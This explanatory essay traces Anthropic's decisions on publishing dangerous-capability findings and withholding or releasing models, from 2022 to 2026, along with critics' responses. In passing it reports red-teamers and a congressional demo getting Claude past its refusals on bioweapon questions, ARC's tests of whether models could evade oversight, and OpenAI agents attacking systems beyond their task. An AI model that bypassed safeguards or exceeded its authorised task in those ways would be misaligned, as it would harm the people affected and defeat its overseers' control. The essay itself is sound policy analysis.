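# Anthropic's reasoning on publishing dangerous AI capabilities without speeding up the AI race

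## What Anthropic said in 2023 about publishing and speed

AI companies test their models for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as giving sound advice on making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model has such an ability or may soon have it. One reason to publish these findings is that governments, rival companies and the public can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard about. But publishing them also carries two risks.

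The misuse risk of publication is the chance that a published finding helps or encourages someone to do harm. Suppose a company announces that its model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus. Someone who wants to grow that virus now knows which tool to try and, if the company also publishes the testers' questions, roughly what to ask.

The acceleration risk of publication is the chance that a published finding or demonstration leads rivals or governments to build stronger AI sooner. For example, if Anthropic announced that its model had found serious flaws in widely used software without human help, a competitor that had doubted this was possible would move money and staff to catch up. Leaving out the technical details reduces the risk of misuse considerably but probably reduces the acceleration risk much less, since the announcement alone may prompt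 a rival to act.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) used the term "acceleration risk" in a broader sense, covering falling safety standards and the spread of bad norms as well as faster progress. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to GPT-4's launch would affect this risk. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3. OpenAI called its method experimental, but the forecasters evidently thought that publicity could speed up a race.

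Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company develops and sells the Claude AI models, and its stated purpose is to do safety research on frontier models, which are among the most capable built so far.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023, explained how the company meant to reconcile that purpose with the danger of a race. The computation going into the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and research on "scaling laws" had shown that more computation improves models in predictable ways. Anthropic expected roughly another thousandfold increase over five years, and put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It saw two dangers in this. Nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well, and rapid progress might set off races in which companies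 or nations deploy systems they can't trust.

Some of Anthropic's founders had already seen that people build larger models once they know what those models can do. Several of them had worked out scaling laws in 2019, and Anthropic says those results helped justify training GPT-3, an effort the same team led. GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2.

One might conclude that people worried about safety should stay away from large models. Anthropic gave four reasons for working on them:

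- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems.
- Many safety methods work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers by a written set of principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess their claims.
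- The company's concern was with future models, so it needed to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that only work on large models could do so.

This reason for building frontier models relies on compelling evidence of danger, which can't persuade people outside the company unless they see it. The argument therefore holds only if the company is willing to share its findings publicly.

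Anthropic acknowledged that its position involved "a difficult trade-off". It wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It was equally unwilling to let "excessive caution" confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier, which would slow work it considered vital. It also thought an organisation needs practice at quickly building the latest safety research into real systems. It called weighing these concerns "a balancing act" and gave no formula for doing so.

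That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the premises. Anthropic staff also posted the document on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and one commenter there started from the same uncertainty but argued for the opposite policy. The commenter wrote that if larger models keep surprising their makers, the prudent course is to stop scaling and work out how abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn enough from the models they already have. Anthropic thought they couldn't, mostly because of what it expected from systems that nobody had yet built.

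### What to publish

Anthropic sorted its research into three categories. One of these, *capabilities* research, makes AI systems better at tasks in general, for instance by making language models more efficient. The company said it generally didn't publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This was the only reason it gave, and it didn't mention misuse. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)", citing its 2022 decision to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

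*Alignment capabilities* research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It includes Constitutional AI, debate and automated red teaming (using AI to probe a model for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards). *Alignment science* checks whether those methods work and whether models that look safe are safe. One branch is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Anthropic stated no general rule on publishing for either category, but it wrote of releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". At least one reader on LessWrong understood the policy as keeping capabilities work private and publishing the rest.

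An Anthropic employee corrected that reading in the Anthropic thread, writing that the company didn't regard any research area as "blanket safe to publish". For each release, the employee wrote, it weighed the expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and it had a formal review for hard cases involving "infohazards", information that can do harm by spreading. The employee declined to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish, saying that doing so wouldn't be responsible. That is a reasonable position, but it meant outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was applying its procedure well.

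### The duty to sound the alarm

The value of a warning depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, which Anthropic didn't claim to know. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are extensions of familiar problems such as deliberate misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially an unsolvable problem, and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

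Anthropic wrote that in the pessimistic scenario its role would be to gather as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and "to sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act to stop the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were nearly that bad, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Because the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, the company said it should act as if it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

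This duty covers only AI systems that their makers can't make safe, so it wouldn't apply to a finding that a perfectly obedient model could help a terrorist. The better basis for publishing such a finding is the more general point about producing compelling evidence if large models prove very dangerous.

Anthropic also named no threshold at which it would raise the alarm. In the Anthropic thread, an employee said the company's collective view was close to an even spread over the possibilities, called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying", and said the first goal was to be able to recognise that scenario. A critic replied that the company was still scaling up its models, had said little about how an alarm would work and had made no binding commitment. That criticism was accurate in March 2023. Anthropic didn't think the systems then available posed an imminent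 concern, which may explain why it gave so little detail about its plan.

Anthropic's later experience suggests that raising an alarm is harder than the 2023 document implied. In September 2023 the company issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which tied safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. It hoped that evidence of a model reaching one of the policy's thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic (2026) conceded that this mostly hadn't happened. Test results had often been too ambiguous to settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and this uncertainty left the company with "a weak external case" for action by others. If publishing a finding persuades fewer people than Anthropic hoped, the benefit to weigh against the two risks is smaller.

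### Findings that are also demonstrations

Finding that a model has a dangerous capability doesn't improve any AI system, so it isn't capabilities research. Anthropic listed testing for dangerous failure modes among its safety programmes, which suggests that it should publish the results. But the way to convince a sceptical official that a model can do something dangerous is to show the model doing it, which also demonstrates frontier ability, and Anthropic had promised to be careful about demonstrating that. Stronger evidence of a danger also gives rivals stronger evidence that the ability is within reach. One commenter in the Anthropic thread thought that in most cases "the fact that something is possible is most of the secret", but allowed that some results depend on a clever trick that outsiders would still have to find.

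Anthropic could limit the risk of speeding up the race by choosing who saw a dangerous capability. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, wrote in the Anthropic thread about showing Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of US lawmakers. As Clark remembered it, the demonstration included getting Claude past its safeguards until it went along with a question about making rabies airborne, to show how loose some of the safety measures on such models were. A briefing like this reaches people who can act and gives competitors less information than publishing would. It could still speed up the race, since governments can decide to build faster once they have seen what a model can do.

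Safety methods raise a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model better behaved and a much better product. Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field often debated whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and said it was. Its reasons were that Constitutional AI and other later methods had built on RLHF, that RLHF made models more useful for alignment research, and that showing alignment work makes models more valuable might encourage other developers to invest in safety.

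The reader who had asked about the publishing line found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's caution over Claude. If much of what made Claude impressive came from RLHF and similar methods, then by holding the model back Anthropic had in effect held back alignment capabilities research for fear of its side effects. The same reader pointed out in the Anthropic thread that alignment science can also contribute to capabilities. A Stanford laboratory had just published Hyena, a design meant to rival the standard language model architecture with less computation, and its creators credited work on mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration. Anthropic's categories are based on the purpose of research, so they don't account for the risk that other people will use it to accelerate AI.

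Nobody has measured how large that effect is. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and addressed arguments that such research had done more harm than good. Commenters on the post disagreed widely about how much AI investment to attribute to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. One thought other causes left $50–125 billion to be explained by products like ChatGPT. Another was willing to attribute $10 billion to it, or 2–5% of the total, and guessed that an increase of that size might bring forward human-level AI by one or two weeks. These are rough guesses about a product launch, and the effect of publishing a training method could be smaller or larger.

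### Incentives and promises

Anthropic was asking readers to trust it to make these judgements in private. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes last updated in April 2023, found the document "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk, largely because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. Matuschak wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that any claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. Matuschak also asked how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, and whether they would take any notice of its published safety work. The notes quote Oliver, of Lightcone, as saying that without trust in its leadership Anthropic was only "adding another player to an AI arms race".

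Matuschak also objected that Anthropic's account of the risks left out "bad people doing bad things". This is nearly right. The two main dangers Anthropic named were AI systems with the wrong goals and social disruption, and it mentioned deliberate misuse only in passing, under the optimistic scenario. The complaint about other laboratories is a little too strong, because Anthropic did hope that profitable alignment methods would draw other developers into safety work, though it said so in only one sentence of a long document.

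A company that keeps its capabilities research private slows its rivals down, but it also protects its trade secrets, so an observer can infer little about its motive. Holding back an impressive demonstration is better evidence of motive, because the company may lose attention and investment by doing so.

Anthropic offered two promises in place of trust. It said that "in the near future" it would make commitments that outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if safety standards could be met, and that it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models' abilities and safety. It moved quickly on outside evaluation. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), about tests of GPT-4 and Claude, appeared nine days after the document. METR later separated from ARC, the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes explained that ARC's tests looked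 at whether models could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The promise about development had a more mixed history. The RSP followed within seven months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, which partly answers Matuschak's question about whether anyone would pay attention. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing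 ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but it is also the kind of competitive pressure that Matuschak had said the 2023 document needed to address.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since discussed that pressure openly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt published safety methods and copy responsible practices. Amodei conceded that this works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) accepted the warning about commercial incentives but pointed out that it came from the head of a company that was winning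 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Outside reviewers can now evaluate some of Anthropic's decisions about what to publish. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic issues regular risk reports and lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for removing material from the public versions. Public safety here means preventing misuse by withholding information that someone could exploit to cause harm. Acceleration, the reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for keeping research private, isn't on the list, although the company says the list isn't complete. Outside reviewers who see the fuller text must publish a judgement on whether the cuts are justified, but the policy requires this review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could dramatically speed up research.

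## Keeping the first Claude private in 2022

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it took care over demonstrating what its models could do, and gave as an example its decision in 2022 not to release a working chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months after that decision, and the race Anthropic had hoped to avoid began anyway.

### What Anthropic decided

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of a public launch. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic published this account in March 2023, when it had already seen the effects of ChatGPT's release.

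In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo dates the decision to the summer of 2022, when the company had roughly 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he chose to continue internal safety testing because a launch might trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut".

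Amodei sounded surer on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. Anthropic felt free to release Claude after another company launched first, he said, "but probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision to wait very expensive and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars, but both claims are guesses about sales that never happened.

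The dates are consistent, since Anthropic could still have been deciding in the summer whether to release a model it had trained in the spring. The reasons differ a little more. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned safety research in a passage about not speeding up AI progress, while Amodei's later interviews put the fear of a race first. All three accounts are about acceleration, and none gives misuse as a reason.

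The two accounts also imply different rules for when to release. The 2023 wording suggests waiting until public models have nearly caught up, while the podcast version suggests waiting until somebody else starts the race. ChatGPT's release met both conditions, so the outcome doesn't show which rule Anthropic was following.

### How the secret got out

The delay may have done less good than Amodei hoped, because OpenAI found out about the model. According to a June 2026 Reuters report based on four people familiar with the matter, published in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. At one point OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then rumours of Anthropic's chatbot arrived in mid-November 2022, and chief executive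 Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

Karen Hao gives much the same account in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She writes that OpenAI executives heard Anthropic was testing a chatbot and hurried to launch first. Hao and Reuters both relied on people close to OpenAI, possibly some of the same ones, so her account only partly confirms Reuters's. The suspicion dates back to at least March 2023, when a commenter on LessWrong guessed, with about 30% confidence, that ChatGPT existed in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

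Keeping a model private stops the public from using it and makes its methods harder to copy. It doesn't reliably hide the model's existence, because employees talk and outsiders see demonstrations. A rival can then learn from rumours that something is possible, or that a competitor is about to launch it. OpenAI had strong language models of its own and hardly needed to learn that chatbots were possible. The prospect of coming second seems to have motivated Altman. If the Reuters sources are right, OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot but either didn't hear that Anthropic was holding it back or didn't trust Anthropic to keep doing so.

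By rough arithmetic, the leak may have halved the delay Anthropic could have achieved by keeping Claude private. In Perrigo's account, Anthropic decided about three months before ChatGPT came out, so an immediate release of Claude might have started the boom in late August 2022. If OpenAI had heard nothing and launched with GPT-4, the boom might have started in mid-March 2023. Complete secrecy could therefore have delayed the boom by six or seven months. The actual delay was about three months, which fits Amodei's "few months".

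Every step of that calculation is uncertain. A launch by a 50-person startup might have attracted little notice. OpenAI had considered the March date but not committed to it, and might have launched earlier for other reasons. If the first public chatbot had run on GPT-4, it might have caused a bigger shock than ChatGPT did and attracted more investment. The early boom also had some benefit from Anthropic's point of view because, as Perrigo notes, ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that had worried Amodei for years.

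### Why restraint by one company may not hold

Amodei compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a chatbot and must choose whether to wait or launch. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Each number includes money, standing, and the benefit to that company of a slower, safer industry.

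| | OpenAI waits | OpenAI launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic waits** | Anthropic 4, OpenAI 4 | Anthropic 1, OpenAI 5 |
| **Anthropic launches** | Anthropic 5, OpenAI 1 | Anthropic 2, OpenAI 2 |

If OpenAI waits, Anthropic gets 5 points by launching and 4 by waiting. If OpenAI launches, Anthropic gets 2 by launching and 1 by waiting. Launching is worth one point more in either case, and the same is true for OpenAI. So both launch and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had waited. If only one company waits out of principle, it gets 1 and the race still happens because the other launches.

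Waiting would become the better choice for both companies if a law penalized an early launcher by more than one point, or if caution earned a reward of more than one point. Amodei hopes to create such a reward with the "Race to the Top". In the second of two essays on slowing AI development, Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, Amodei wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

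Companies also have more reason to wait if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company waits until the other launches, then launches in every later round. Launching first gains a company one point now and loses it two in each round that follows. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. This only works if each company can see what the other did and the first launch isn't so valuable that later rounds hardly matter. Amodei called Anthropic's position in 2022 a "one-time overhang", which suggests that the first launch was unusually valuable.

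The prisoner's dilemma doesn't quite fit the Reuters account, however. In the table, OpenAI does better by launching no matter what Anthropic does, so a rumour about Anthropic shouldn't have changed its plans, but apparently it did. The model may fit better if launching alone is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because a rushed product is risky. Each company then prefers to do what it expects the other to do. If *q* is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, and launching is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Waiting is better only when *q* is above one half.

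On this reading, OpenAI was content to take its time until the rumour convinced it that Anthropic probably wouldn't wait. If so, secrecy did some harm, because a believable public promise to hold Claude back might have kept *q* high. But such a promise would also have revealed that Claude existed, and OpenAI would have had little reason to trust a promise from a young company that needed money.

### The delay as a signal

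Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took a more favourable view of the delay in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how companies and governments can make their intentions about AI believable. They argued that observers should give more weight to costly signals, meaning words or actions that require the sender to sacrifice something. They thought Anthropic had sent such a signal by holding Claude back until another company had released a similar product. In their view, Anthropic gave up possible revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to encourage. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor, and Altman objected to the paper.

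This reading has considerable merit, and Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more because of the decision. But a signal can't slow a race unless rivals receive it in time, and Anthropic explained its reasons publicly in March 2023, after OpenAI had already reacted to the rumour. Withholding Claude is decent evidence about Anthropic's motives in 2022, but it failed to persuade OpenAI to wait.

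### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Many people took the 2022 decision as a sign that Anthropic would always study the most powerful models in private and release only models that didn't advance on what others had already made public. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it presented the largest version as better than competitors' models. Perrigo wrote that by some measures it was the most capable publicly available AI system, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

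Critics accused the company of breaking its word. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Those with that impression included Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and a LessWrong user who had discussed the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later systems that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Critics also pointed to a leaked pitch to investors, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

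Anthropic employees replied that the company had never made such a commitment. One recalled colleagues saying they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, but took this as general thinking about strategy. Other defenders noted that Claude 3 barely beat GPT-4, which was a year old, and that OpenAI surely had something stronger in development. They also argued that the RSP had already replaced this vague caution with a clear rule that Anthropic could build stronger models as long as its safeguards kept up with them.

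The critics haven't produced a written promise, and the 2023 document committed Anthropic only to being "thoughtful" about demonstrations. Their complaint that Anthropic misled people is harder to dismiss, because several people who dealt with Amodei separately came away with the same belief, and that belief helped the company recruit staff and raise money. If Anthropic knew about the misunderstanding, it should have corrected it before releasing Claude 3.

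### Giving up the promise to pause alone

The RSP did contain a written promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. In terms of the table, Anthropic had promised to wait whatever OpenAI did. Its reason for withdrawing the promise was that less careful rivals would carry on regardless, which is the outcome in the table where the company that waits gets 1 point and its rival gets 5. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic also blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

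A promise like this is credible only if breaking it hurts the company that made it. Three months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The withdrawal plainly didn't scare off investors, so other companies have little reason to put much faith in a similar promise from anyone.

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the case for a pause that several companies would observe together. Their report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. They wrote that this hadn't happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and they published internal figures to show how far AI was already speeding up AI research:

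- Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits.
- Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
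- The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the paper said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The 129 moments had been picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

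Anthropic had kept quiet in 2022, but now it was telling the world that its models made its own research much faster, which could persuade a rival to spend more on automating research. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as wanting to "give people a sense of what's coming". He wanted lawmakers to understand the subject before they began hearing about it in earnest. That is a reason to warn people, but the report doesn't discuss whether the warning might itself speed up the race. The added risk was probably modest, since other leading companies could measure the same effect themselves. Still, Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering that same week, and figures like these can attract investors as well as alarm lawmakers.

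Favaro and Clark wrote that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. A useful pause would need several leading companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They thought this would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who quietly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

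### Asking everyone to slow down

Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry had to slow down in making models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies should coordinate on limits to progress, and that governments should then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to having such evaluators.

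Rivals responded well to that offer. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk agreed with the essay in three words. President Trump rejected pacing AI, which he considered a gift to China, though Amodei later noted that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to admitting evaluators. Admitting evaluators barely reduces a company's lead, so Altman's quick agreement is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a real delay.

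Amodei also wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This seems to conflict with the podcast explanation of the 2022 decision, which was partly about having enough time to build AI safely. The two can be reconciled if starting the race later would also have delayed today's more dangerous models, but then slowing down in 2023 might have helped for the same reason.

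Other people had stopped giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the organisers also objected that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause and was presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They included Nobel laureates and campaigners for a pause, but also people who want AI built as fast as possible and a few founders of other AI companies.

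Amodei had already answered much of this. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he defended the company's record with examples that included holding back Claude Mythos for four months. In the second essay, published twelve days after the statement, Amodei denied that the Race to the Top meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI, and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considered a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't persuaded, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes others race, and that by Amodei's own admission it could set much of that example from second place.

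The essay did announce a new delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. This second measure is aimed directly at acceleration. Because Anthropic announced both measures, rivals heard about its restraint from the company itself, which they hadn't in 2022.

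Anthropic may not be able to keep making such delays. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) writes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 believes the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay at that point would let a rival overtake it.

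## Publishing biology findings without the details

In July 2023 Anthropic published its conclusions about a dangerous AI capability related to biological weapons, but shared the evidence only with a smaller audience. Its reason for withholding the evidence was different from its reason for keeping Claude private the year before.

### What Anthropic tested and found

*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether its model would produce harmful biological information. The experts used a secure version without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools, and they learned how to get past the model's refusals. Anthropic and the experts worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be.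 Accuracy and frequency mattered because doing harm often takes many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of risk.

The experts found that models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic expected that access to tools could make models more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with the internet alone, and could let them do things they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It thought the danger could become real in two to three years rather than five or more.

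Anthropic also reported two mitigations, both already in its public model. Changes to training helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. Anthropic said these changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs, but gave no figures. Automated filters made it harder to collect the series of expert-level answers that an attacker would need.

### Who learned what

How much people learned depended on who they were:

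- The public got the conclusions above, with no test questions, scores or examples.
- US officials and other AI companies got briefings on the details.
- Any senator who was interested could have a private briefing.
- AI companies could also join a disclosure process that Anthropic was piloting, in which they would tell each other about risks and ways to reduce them.

Dario Amodei described the disclosure process to a Senate subcommittee as "less about reporting to the public, more about making the other companies aware" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

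The only reason Anthropic gave for withholding the details was that they were "highly sensitive", which in a post about biological weapons almost certainly refers to misuse. Anthropic also did not give acceleration as a reason for withholding test results in Amodei's testimony or in its 2025 article on biological risk. It offered the details to rival AI companies, the ones that might have sped up, which suggests that acceleration wasn't the concern.

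Withholding the details probably did little to reduce the risk of speeding up the AI race, because rivals could still learn from the public conclusions that models sometimes reached expert level in a difficult science and improved with size.

### The warning to the Senate

The day before Anthropic published its post, Amodei testified to the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) promised to describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He said that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI systems at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

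The testimony also explained why Amodei expected such fast progress. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by about 6 to 20 a year, or by 30 to 8,000 over two to three years. Models would clearly become much stronger, but the calculation can't show how strong a model has to be to supply the missing biology, so senators had to rely on the unpublished tests for that.

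In writing, Amodei limited the forecast to a world without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations", but he left that condition out of his spoken statement. Near the end of the hearing, he gave senators dates to prepare for: "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". Senators from both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

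Amodei also explained why Anthropic builds AI if the risks are so severe. He argued that the benefits would be profound if the risks could be managed, and that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power to adversaries. He added that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier can develop safety methods and "see ahead and warn about risks". That March, *Core views on AI safety* had also included warning about risks in its case for building frontier models.

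Amodei advised Congress that the United States should secure its supply of chips and protect its AI models from theft to keep its lead. He also recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He acknowledged that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary, though he hoped companies would instead race to meet the standards. He saw the two recommendations as complementary, because a secure lead would give America room to regulate its own companies.

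That position is coherent, but it carries some risk of speeding up the AI race. Amodei told a government that AI could soon change the balance of power between nations and that the government should stay ahead. Lawmakers could easily act on that and neglect the tests. Amodei didn't discuss whether his warning could itself encourage a race.

### A warning that outsiders couldn't check

Amodei told the senators that regulation would be a "rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risk (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). But most people could not examine Anthropic's own measurements.

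A few months later, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) made this objection in *Propaganda or science*, which followed up the biology citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence it cited, but objected that they rested on data "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". 1a3orn asked what a "small" effect meant, whether the model would still help someone who also had biology textbooks, and whether the experts had spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online. Anthropic had listed a comparison with a search engine under future research, so readers couldn't tell what its claim about the internet was based on.

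1a3orn exaggerated slightly, since Anthropic had briefed officials and other companies. Amodei testified that everyone briefed in government and private research institutes found the results "disquieting". But that is second-hand evidence, and we can't tell from it whether anyone with a reason to doubt the findings had examined them.

An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, replied in the comments on *Propaganda or science* that people in the field often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share. For example, describing a realistic way for an amateur to recreate a deadly virus could make someone more likely to try. The employee conceded that a person who has misread secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn agreed that the need for secrecy was a real difficulty, but said an organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach".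 1a3orn said it should state what would prove it wrong and pay trusted critics to work with it.

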